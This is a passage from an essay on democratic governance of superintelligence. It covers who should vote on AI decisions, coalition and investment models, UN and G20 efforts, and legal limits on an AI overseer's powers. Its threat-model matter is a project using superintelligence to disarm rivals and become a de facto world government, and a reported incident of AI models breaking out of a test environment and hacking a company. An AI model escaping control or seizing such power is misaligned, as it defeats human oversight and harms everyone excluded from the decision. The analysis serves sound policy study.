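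Critics object that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. A vote on the contract-signing agents might have to include a supplier in Portugal who deals with them but not the shop next door. Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging procedures and needn't be a procedure itself. Someone who wants to maximise happiness may likewise follow simple rules, such as keeping promises, because nobody can calculate the effects of every act. The objection is weakest for superintelligence, because if a failure would harm everyone, there is no need to work out who is affected.

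Miller's deeper objection is that having a stake in a decision doesn't give people a right to help make it. Job applicants have a lot at stake and can demand fair consideration, but they don't get a vote on the hiring panel. A vote may also do little to protect people. If a neighbouring country with a million voters joined the referendum and all of them voted no, they would lose by 30 million to 21 million.

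The comparison with job applicants works less well for a global risk. An applicant chose to apply and can try elsewhere, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that escapes control. A hiring panel also has a duty to be impartial, while few people expect a national electorate to be. People abroad therefore have a good claim to something stronger than a promise that voters will consider their interests.

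A narrower principle gives a vote to everyone subject to a decision, meaning those who must obey it or whom the authorities can force to obey. Miller finds this a more plausible basis for voting rights, because enforceable laws shape people's lives and expose them to domination, and a vote gives them some protection. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes the affected and subjected principles as the leading ones in the debate, ahead of one that would give the decision to people with shared national, social or cultural ties.

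But the subjection principle gives an odd result in the referendum. A law that licenses the company doesn't bind anyone abroad, so people there would have no vote even if the system might kill them. Arrhenius considers legal subjection too narrow for a similar reason. Danes don't have to obey Swedish rules on maintaining nuclear plants, but they could suffer from an accident at a plant just across the water from Copenhagen.

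If the country succeeded, however, it could use its superintelligence to shut down rival projects abroad, and it would then be enforcing its decisions on the whole world. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Miller discusses, argues that states already reach beyond their borders when they make terrorism or drug trafficking a crime wherever it happens. Miller replies that a law most foreigners have never heard of doesn't shape their lives. A worldwide ban on building advanced AI, enforced by a superintelligence, would surely shape their lives. Yet foreigners would qualify for a vote only once the enforcement began, when it would be too late to vote against building the system.

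Miller's own approach is more useful here. He separates where a decision applies, who makes it, and which issues are on the agenda, and argues that a mismatch between them can justify changing any of the three. Oxford City Council decides on rubbish collection but not health services, and this doesn't make it undemocratic. A country could likewise decide who may use AI agents within its borders without having the right to decide alone whether anyone may build a system that endangers the whole world. A treaty could let representatives of people abroad delay or block such a system and leave other decisions to the national public, so people abroad wouldn't need a vote in every national referendum.

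### One government or a coalition of democracies

Without such a treaty, a single government might decide for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned and controlled by the US government would exclude the other 95.8%. Even Americans might have little say. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after Roosevelt died.

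Such a project might also end up governing the world without anyone planning it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen.

1. Developers find a way to make AGI follow the principles they give it.
2. The first project to build AGI chooses those principles, and by default its governing board has the last word on them.
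3. AI then improves so quickly that the project has superintelligence while everyone else is far behind.
4. Unless others stop it in time, the project could disarm rival armies, prevent anyone else from building superintelligence and automate almost the whole economy.
5. It would then be a world government in practice, and would share power only if it chose to.

The third step is the most doubtful. Forethought accepts that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated the progress would be, and that competitors might soon catch up. It considers a private company the type of project least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government is much stronger at the start and could seize control of it. Other countries might restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

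Forethought draws some "weakly held" conclusions about how to prepare for this possibility. Governments should lead the project, because company boards have no experience governing political power. Several democracies should share control, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. The agreement should expire after a set number of years, because people would be better at designing a world government once they had more time and advanced AI to help. Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty.

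Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with more for larger countries. The shares would be fixed because AGI might let a country increase its population very rapidly, for example by creating digital citizens. Suppose one member has 300 million people and another has 100 million. If votes were proportional to population, the larger country would start with 75%. The smaller one could then create 900 million digital citizens and take 77%. Fixed shares would prevent this, but the larger country would keep 75% of the votes with only 23% of the people. Forethought acknowledges that the shares could become very disproportionate.

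Forethought gives several reasons for not including every country. The United States is unlikely to give up so much power, and pressure to do so might make it go ahead alone. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of people approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought also argues that including every country would add relatively little moral diversity. Expanding representation from one ruler to a hundred million people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while expanding it from hundreds of millions to eight billion is only about a tenfold increase.

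The point about the United States is the most persuasive of these. The survey was about governing one's own country, so it is weak evidence of how people would vote on a global project, and 31% is not reassuring. The comparison of multiples may be right about moral diversity, but it has no bearing on consent, because seven billion people still have a claim to a say even if another billion already have one.

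### Lasting decisions during a temporary arrangement

A temporary coalition could make permanent decisions while most of humanity is outside it. Suppose democracies with a billion people sign a ten-year agreement, and their project builds superintelligence in the third year. Seven out of eight people in the world then have no vote on which principles it follows, who may build a rival or who owns resources in space. In the tenth year, the members renegotiate as promised and invite everyone else to take part. But the newcomers have nothing to bargain with, so the members can refuse their demands without losing anything.

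Forethought's precedent for an interim agreement is Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite communications network. Bostrom writes that the United States dominated it at first and other countries gradually gained more power. But those countries had alternatives. The Soviet Union and its allies built a competing network, Intersputnik, and several other countries launched their own satellites. An AGI project that could prevent competition would have much less reason to share control.

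Assurances to outsiders might not last either. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Other countries could at least give Ukraine weapons, whereas a country facing the only superintelligence might have no ally strong enough to help.

By Forethought's own reasoning, a coalition would also be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single government, because it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. Its members could check one another, but they might all agree to benefit themselves at other countries' expense.

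Supporters of a coalition can reply that a single government or company acting alone would exclude more people, and that waiting for every country to agree might let one do so. This is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a national project, but it doesn't give the coalition a right to settle questions that could wait. The agreement could forbid members from claiming resources in space or permanently fixing a superintelligence's principles without a wider body's approval. Somebody would still need enough power to enforce that against the coalition.

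### Assemblies, councils and shareholders

Other proposals would give people outside the leading AI countries a role from the start. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* calls for a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA. Citizens' assemblies would set goals and "red lines" for AI, and a body of experts answerable to them would turn these into technical standards. Towns and countries would still make local decisions, such as whether to allow a data centre. In a global assembly with 1,000 seats allotted by population, Americans would hold about 42.

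GAIA would rely mostly on existing governments and institutions to enforce its decisions, for instance by restricting chips, regulating companies or going to court. One Project argues that it could work without China or other autocracies if enough of the democracies that control the chip supply chain cooperated. Those democracies would then have the final say in practice, because the assembly could do little if it voted to halt an American model and they refused to act. One Project describes the recommendations of France's climate assembly as binding, but President Macron dropped or weakened several, and GAIA could have the same problem with many governments at once.

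Organisers launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, according to *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025). It was to begin with climate change and take up AI in early 2026. None of the three governments named controls a leading AI developer, so their support would not make the assembly's decisions binding on such a developer.

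Goertzel's 2004 essay left open how a broad group could decide about AI, but he later helped write a more detailed plan. *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, proposes a global constitution with two councils. A Governance Council would oversee AGI, and an Ethics Council would advise it. The Governance Council could receive "intervention powers" to use if there was a clear and imminent threat to public safety or critical infrastructure, or if an AGI intentionally violated human rights.

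Those triggers resemble the limits on the overseer of the contract-signing agents, but the framework doesn't specify what an intervention may involve, how long it may last or who can overrule it. The same council would also set policy direction, so it would oversee its own decisions. On the boundary problem, the framework calls for a "transparent democratic process" that represents experts, wisdom traditions and advocates for ecosystems, among others, but it doesn't settle who would get to vote.

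Bostrom's open global investment model would let people around the world buy influence over AGI. One or more companies would develop it under a government's safety rules, and foreign citizens and governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom argues that this would use property law that already works, give rival powers a stake in the project's success and be much easier to set up than a project under the United Nations.

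Shares can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and Class C shares might go to founders. If investors around the world held a million Class A shares and the founders held 1,001 Class C shares, the founders would win every vote while owning about 0.1% of the company.

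Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and nearly 1 if one person has everything, to compare the fairness of his open investment model with that of a US government project. A US project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal influence over it. Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is therefore slightly less unequal, but a poor farmer in Malawi has no vote under either. Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations and state investment funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them. That might help, but these people would depend on someone else's decision to include them, which is far from the equal say Christiano thinks people are owed.

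The company's home government would keep the strongest safety powers. It could block a product or stop development until the company met certain standards. Bostrom also describes a check for foreign governments. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and at least four messages were required, any six countries could halt the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not. Bostrom intends this to protect investors if the home government tries to seize the company. The same keys could let foreign governments stop a dangerous system without the home government's cooperation.

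The arrangements divide power roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Who makes the main decisions | Who could stop a dangerous system | Who has little or no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | That government and, at best, its voters | The same government | Everyone abroad |
| Coalition of democracies | Member governments, with fixed shares of the vote | The same governments | People in other countries |
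| Global AI Assembly | Citizens' assemblies, with experts writing the standards | Mainly governments that control chips or regulate the companies | People whose governments have no such power |
| Global constitution with two councils | The Governance Council | The Governance Council, in an emergency | Depends on who may choose the Council |
| Open global investment | Company boards and shareholders | The home government, and perhaps foreign governments with keys | People who can't afford shares |

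Bostrom proposes open investment only for the period before full superintelligence. Like Forethought, he expects people to design something better later, with help from more advanced AI. Both plans therefore depend on the first shareholders or governments being willing to give up power then.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed on much less than any of these proposals would require. In September 2026, G20 ministers agreed on a joint text at a meeting in North Carolina, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that they adopted "Carolina principles" that favour research, commercialisation and wider use of new technology. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each industry where they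 can and regulate further only where a technology raises new issues. An AI that improves itself without human direction would presumably raise new issues, but the principles don't oblige anyone to regulate it.

The UK government wants the G20 to go further. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be the aim of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

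- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and quickly report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

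The Compact is still only an aim. Its third guardrail would let experts inspect developers' work but not halt it. The first guardrail doesn't settle whose wishes AI should follow or who may step in, so it leaves the boundary problem open. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI, but the G20 leaves out most of the world's countries and includes some, such as China and Saudi Arabia, that don't hold free national elections.

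The United Nations includes nearly every country, but its AI bodies have even less power. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. They could deliberate but couldn't make binding rules. Governments disagreed even about basic principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while a joint statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Access to AI technology was more promising, but wider access wouldn't give people a say over whether companies build superintelligence.

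The other body is a scientific panel that assesses AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for governments to act. The panel can give governments that evidence sooner, but it can't delay an AI system's release while they read it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel needs to be independent of politics and also understand what governments can use. Giving it the power to halt AI systems would make that balance harder to keep, because its findings could immediately cost a company or country a great deal of money.

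The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also seek "common understandings" between governments on priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue reported that governments still disagreed about what form international institutions should take.

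No UN or G20 process therefore gives either the public or an overseer binding power over AI. If the 30 million voters approved a superintelligence, people abroad could protest and their governments could impose sanctions, but neither UN body on AI could delay the project. The UN Security Council could in principle order a halt, but any of its five permanent members could veto it, including the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

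## How an overseer's powers can be kept limited

A national law could give an overseer the binding power that the UN and the G20 lack. The voters who approved the contract-signing agents gave the overseer such power when they let it suspend a release for 60 days. But their law has gaps. If the testers found a new fault on day 59, the overseer might claim another 60 days, and it could block the agents for good by finding one fault after another. The law also doesn't define a "hidden" payment, so the overseer could count one that the agents merely reported late. Lawmakers have long tried to close such gaps when giving power to other bodies, with mixed results.

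### A fixed subject: the 14-day rule

British politicians faced a similar problem with research on human embryos. Scientists wanted to use embryos to study infertility and miscarriage, but many people thought embryos deserved protection. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a compromise in 1984, and Parliament put it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license each research project.

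The law also lists activities that no licence can authorise. One is keeping an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest. Parliament settled the moral question of how long an embryo may develop in a laboratory, and left the HFEA to judge whether a particular project deserves a licence. Inspectors, journalists and judges can all check the limit by counting days.

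The rule has held even though the regulator wants to change it. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* describes the proposal. The HFEA had no power to adopt the longer limit, so it had to ask the government to change the law. Governments may be slow to respond to such requests. An opinion piece in PoliticsHome complained that ministers had not formally answered the HFEA's 2023 proposals for modernising the Act.

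In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in medicine and biology, recommended a legal maximum of 30 days for growing human embryos in research. Researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a time limit for their project, which the regulator, the HFEA, would enforce. This would give the HFEA more discretion, but only within a limit set by Parliament. Participants in the council's public dialogue had wanted a clear limit in law.

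The 14-day limit on embryo research did not restrict researchers for many years, because in 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory that long. AI developers would run into a fixed limit much sooner. Few measures of AI are also as clear as a number of days. A cap on what an agent may spend is nearly as clear, but a cap on the computing power used in training would miss later models that can do more with less of it. A law that caps computing power should therefore require the legislature to vote on the cap again every year or so.

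The 14-day rule also limits only what the HFEA may permit, so the HFEA may still refuse a project that Parliament would have allowed. An AI overseer that can only halt things is more likely to err by halting too much, so the law governing it should list things it may not halt, such as security fixes for agents already on sale. Suspending a fix would leave customers exposed to the fault.

### An end date: Roman dictators and modern emergencies

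Assis, an independent researcher who has proposed a constitution for a world with AGI, uses Machiavelli to explain why the Roman dictator's six-month limit worked for centuries. On this reading, the time limit and the Senate's mandate would restrain a bad dictator, so the Romans didn't need a virtuous one.

Machiavelli also compared the dictators with a group of ten men whom the Romans appointed around 450 BC to write a code of laws. While a dictator ruled, the Senate and the other magistrates stayed in office, and he could not abolish them. But the Romans suspended the other main offices during the ten lawmakers' term. When that term ended, the lawmakers refused to leave, and according to Roman tradition it took a revolt to remove them.

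The dictator's time limit therefore depended on other people who could enforce it. Sulla won a civil war and became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both commanded loyal armies, so the Senate could do little to stop them. Assis blames the decay of Roman civic customs, but that explanation undermines the claim that the office had made virtue unnecessary.

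Assis would use cryptography to enforce a time limit on emergency powers. In a crisis, one emergency officer, drawn at random from a list, would receive a digital key that worked for 72 hours. The officer couldn't use the key to extend the term or rewrite the constitution, and the officer's orders would expire when it did. Activating the key would require a two-thirds vote in each of two bodies, and everyone who voted yes would give up their official roles until the outcome was known. Computers could automatically reject orders after the key expired, but soldiers and officials could still choose to obey them. The prospect of losing their roles might also discourage people from voting yes in a real emergency.

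Modern emergency powers often legally outlast their deadlines. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it for more than 45 years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019 over an emergency at the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

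In France, parliament decided whether to extend the state of emergency declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and it did so six times. When the emergency ended two years later, a new law had made versions of several emergency powers permanent. Voters might have blamed legislators for any attack that followed a vote against renewal, and few would have thanked them for restoring ordinary liberties.

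South Africa's constitution makes it harder to extend a state of emergency repeatedly. An emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. An AI law could apply the same rule to suspending the agents. If the danger were obvious, 60% of legislators should be willing to extend the suspension, and a majority that wanted a permanent ban could still pass one as an ordinary law.

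### Challenge from below: the yellow card

Lower levels of government can also check a higher authority. In the European Union, for example, national parliaments can make the European Commission review a draft law. They first used this "yellow card" in 2012, against a proposal known as Monti II on the right to strike in cross-border disputes. Each country had two votes, and 18 of the 54 were enough to force a review. Twelve parliamentary chambers with 19 votes between them objected, and the Commission withdrew the draft that September.

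The Commission still denied that the draft intruded on national powers. It said it was withdrawing it because it didn't expect enough support from governments and the European Parliament. The yellow card may have mattered mainly as an early sign that the draft would fail anyway. Parliaments issued two more yellow cards, one in 2013 against a plan for a European public prosecutor and one in 2016 against new rules for workers posted abroad. The Commission kept both proposals, and versions of both became law.

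A similar check on an AI overseer would have to work faster. If regional legislatures had the same eight weeks to challenge the suspension of the agents, their deadline would fall only four days before the suspension lapsed. A one-week deadline would be more useful. Objections should also go to someone who can overrule the overseer, since the Commission's example suggests that a body reviewing its own decision will often keep it. The law could require the national legislature to vote on the suspension once a third of the regions had objected.

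The yellow card's narrow purpose is worth copying. Parliaments are supposed to object only that the EU is acting where member states should, though some of their complaints about Monti II concerned the proposal's content. The equivalent objection to an AI overseer's order would be that it falls outside the overseer's remit. Regional legislators could judge that without repeating the overseer's tests, and they would have less reason than the overseer's own staff to interpret the remit broadly.

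### Procedure: lessons from administrative law

Courts also have to supervise bodies that know more than they do. American courts and legislators have developed rules of administrative law for this. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) applies these rules to when people should let AI systems make governance decisions. The same rules could restrain a human overseer, since they were developed for agencies run by people.

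Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, but the courts have enforced this requirement loosely. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for giving agencies too little guidance only twice, both times in 1935. In 1943 it accepted a mandate to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". A law that let an overseer suspend any release "dangerous to the public" might well pass that test, but it would restrain the overseer much less than a law that allowed suspension only if the agents concealed more than one failed payment in a thousand.

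An agency also needs explicit permission to decide "major questions", those of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general power over emissions to shift electricity generation away from coal. An AI overseer with a general power over unsafe releases would likewise need clearer authority to ban a whole class of AI systems.

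Caputo suggests that thresholds for critical risks may be too important to leave to AI without substantial human instruction, but later allows that an AI could propose the threshold at which a company must fully evaluate a model, as long as the AI has clear guidance and an accountable person can accept or reject the result. The two positions are compatible if the main concern is who makes the final decision.

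Agencies must also give their true reasons when they act, and they can't invent better ones after somebody sues. Judges can enforce this without being experts. In 1983 the Supreme Court considered a regulator's decision to drop a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator had concluded that the rule might do little good, because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court overturned the decision without having to estimate how many lives airbags would save, because the regulator had not explained why it didn't simply require them.

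Under the same rule, an overseer that suspended the agents for hiding payments could not later justify the suspension on the grounds that they bargained too hard. Caputo thinks that people might eventually check an AI's reasons more thoroughly than a human official's, by examining its internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning. That would require methods that reliably show what caused a decision, since an AI could write down a plausible excuse instead of its real reason.

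Public comment is harder to fit into an emergency. Before an agency makes most new rules, it has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. Caputo values the local knowledge that commenters bring. A supplier might know that one bank always confirms failed payments a day late, which the overseer's testers could mistake for concealment. But the overseer can't consult the public for a month while agents empty bank accounts, and American law lets agencies skip this step when they have good cause. The overseer could instead consult people on its testing standards in advance and publish its reasons with each suspension.

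Caputo describes these lessons as preliminary, and parts of the law are changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. That change would help limit an overseer, because if courts accepted its reading of its own mandate, it could gain new powers by changing that reading.

### The trigger: Anthropic's draft bill

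In October 2026, a dispute broke out over how much proof the government should need before it blocks an AI model, after Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

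Independent evaluators would check companies' models and notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. A company could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators on any question. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

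The critics also had little faith in the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price. Commerce could never set standards for them or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as AI improved. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. But Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better on company security and on models that escape containment.

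Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants to reverse the order, so that the government takes a dangerous model down first and the company can then quickly challenge the decision in court. The article quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace dangers. He added that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody could use that power.

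Cimino added that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic would also rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had not read the draft and thought the team had gone beyond its task.

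Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. The export controls of June 2026 had cut off every customer's access to two of its models. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order was issued on 12 June and that the company announced on 30 June that it had been withdrawn. Yet the draft might not prevent a repeat. It would bar other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would leave export controls in place. A government that couldn't satisfy the court could use export controls again, which would be easier, so the strict trigger might have little effect on the officials most likely to abuse their power.

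The word "imminent" would also be a problem. Roll Call reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If an evaluator saw similar behaviour before a release, it would be strong evidence that the model could escape, but weak evidence that a billion dollars of damage was about to follow. If the company planned to publish the model's weights the next morning, waiting for better evidence would make any later order useless.

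The law could instead require stronger evidence for longer halts. Reasonable suspicion might justify a halt of three days, and a failed test that a second team had repeated might justify 60. Anything longer would need approval from a court or legislature. Officials could then act quickly before an irreversible step, but one worrying test wouldn't be enough to keep a product off the market for months.

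### False alarms and short halts

The standard of proof matters so much because a good test can still produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. The following numbers are an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 1% of releases are dangerous, and that an overseer catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 releases:

- 100 are dangerous, and the overseer halts 90 of them.
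- 9,900 are safe, and the overseer halts 495 of them.

The overseer halts 585 releases in total, and only 90 of those halts, about 15%, are justified.

The overseer therefore makes 5.5 needless suspensions for each dangerous release it catches, which is worthwhile only if the danger is serious enough.

Now suppose a release stops only if two equally good overseers both flag it. If their errors are independent, they will both flag 81% of dangerous releases (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.25% of safe ones (0.05 × 0.05). They will halt 81 dangerous releases and about 25 safe ones, so about 77% of the halts are justified. But they will let through 19 dangerous releases, compared with 10 for a single overseer.

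Two overseers that use the same tests, or rely on the same AI system to read the results, will often make the same mistakes. If each flags a release with probability *p*, the chance that both flag it is

P(both flag) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their judgments. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always agree. Even a small correlation undoes much of the improvement:

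| Who must agree to a halt | Dangerous releases halted, out of 100 | Safe releases halted, out of 9,900 | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two, independent (ρ = 0) | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two, ρ = 0.1 | 82 | 72 | 53% |
| Two, ρ = 0.3 | 84 | 166 | 34% |
| Two that always agree (ρ = 1) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

If two overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, then when one wrongly flags a safe release, the other will too about a third of the time. Errors could also be correlated under Anthropic's draft. An evaluator, the Commerce Department and a judge might all have to be convinced, but Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator's tests missed a danger, Commerce and the judge would probably miss it too. A second evaluator that designed its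 own tests would help more than another official reading the same report.

Limiting the law to fewer kinds of releases also reduces false alarms. If it covered only a high-risk group of releases, 10% of which were dangerous, two-thirds of a single overseer's halts would be justified, even if its tests were no more accurate. The overseer would miss any danger outside that group, so the legislature would have to choose the group carefully.

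Shorter halts reduce the delay caused by the remaining mistakes. Suppose one overseer can stop a release for only seven days, after which the halt lapses unless the legislature extends it to 60. During that week a second, independent team repeats the tests, and the legislature follows its findings. The 495 safe releases stopped by mistake still lose a week each, but only about 25 lose the full 60 days. The total needless delay falls from 29,700 days to about 4,800 if the two teams' errors are uncorrelated, or to about 12,300 if the correlation is 0.3. But some dangerous releases that the overseer had rightly stopped would go ahead after a week because the second team missed the problem. There would be nine of these if the teams' errors were uncorrelated.

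These savings disappear if legislators extend every halt automatically, as they may be tempted to do after a frightening news story. If they don't meet, every dangerous release the overseer stopped goes ahead on day eight. The law should therefore require a vote within the week, perhaps by a standing committee that can meet at short notice, and should give those voting both the overseer's results and the second team's.

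Letting the release go ahead if nobody votes is reasonable for payment agents. For a superintelligence, voters could instead require approval in advance, as British law does for embryo research, so that a missed vote would delay the project.

### How mandates grow

An overseer can stay accurate and still end up doing far more than voters approved. Its staff have reason to interpret their powers broadly, because the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to stop but will rarely notice a useful product they delayed. Legislators may also give it extra work because it already has testers and a budget. After a few years, an office that voters created to check for hidden payments might be checking chatbots for political bias.

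The pressure to expand an overseer's mandate grows with its ability. Rost argues that if a superintelligence could do any job better than any human institution, this pressure would be "structural and unrelenting". Each new task might look sensible by itself. Rost responds that local self-government has value even when a higher authority would be more efficient, and that the boundaries between the two should be explicit enough for a court to enforce.

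American surveillance law shows how a mandate can grow in secret. The Patriot Act let the government obtain business records that were "relevant to" a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a special court accepted that this covered records of a large share of Americans' phone calls, on the theory that some of them might prove relevant. The court heard only from the government, and the public didn't know how the court had interpreted the law. The power had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times, even though many members didn't understand how the government was using it.

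The contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. When the power was due to expire again that June, Congress this time ended the bulk collection and allowed only narrower requests. The expiry date had achieved little while the programme was secret, but once people knew about it, Congress had to decide by that date whether to continue it. An overseer's powers should therefore expire regularly, and before each renewal vote the overseer should have to publish every order it has made and how it has interpreted its triggers.

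Limits are hardest to stretch when outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether a suspension has lasted more than 60 days, whereas only a few specialists can judge whether a model poses an "unacceptable" risk. Rost warns that checks which seem independent may fail together because they all depend on people's ability to understand the overseer. If nobody else could follow its test results, judges, legislators and regional assemblies would all have to take them on trust. But they could still tell when a suspension had reached its time limit, and refuse to extend it if nobody had justified it to them.

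The rules for changing the overseer's mandate also need protection, because people are most willing to widen it during an emergency. The US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election, so voters have a chance to object first. An AI law could likewise delay any expansion of the overseer's powers, while letting reductions take effect immediately. If the next election were too far off, a referendum could be held within six months instead. Until the vote, the overseer would have only its existing powers.

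## An AI system as the overseer

A human office can take weeks to test a new model, and companies may bribe, frighten or outwit its staff. Some writers therefore propose making an AI system the overseer. The oldest detailed proposals come from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". But an AI able to prevent every disaster would need far more power than an overseer normally has.

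### The Singularity Steward

In 2004, Goertzel expected that genetic engineering, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, would eventually let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. He doubted that people would give up such technologies or become less violent. One remedy was a "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat smarter than humans that would watch the whole world and stop anyone from building anything so dangerous. The Singularity is the point at which AI drives progress too fast for people to follow.

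The Steward would aim to keep itself and humanity much as they were, and would try to become smarter only if it faced an outside threat such as an alien invasion. Goertzel thought a stable system like this would be much easier to design than one that kept rewriting itself.

The Steward would also study superintelligence, very slowly, with selected scientists. Its designers would hard-wire a rule into its code that it could move towards building a superintelligence only if both it and the vast majority of people agreed. The Steward could therefore refuse even if 95% of people wanted to go ahead, and if only 60% did, the other 40% could presumably stop them.

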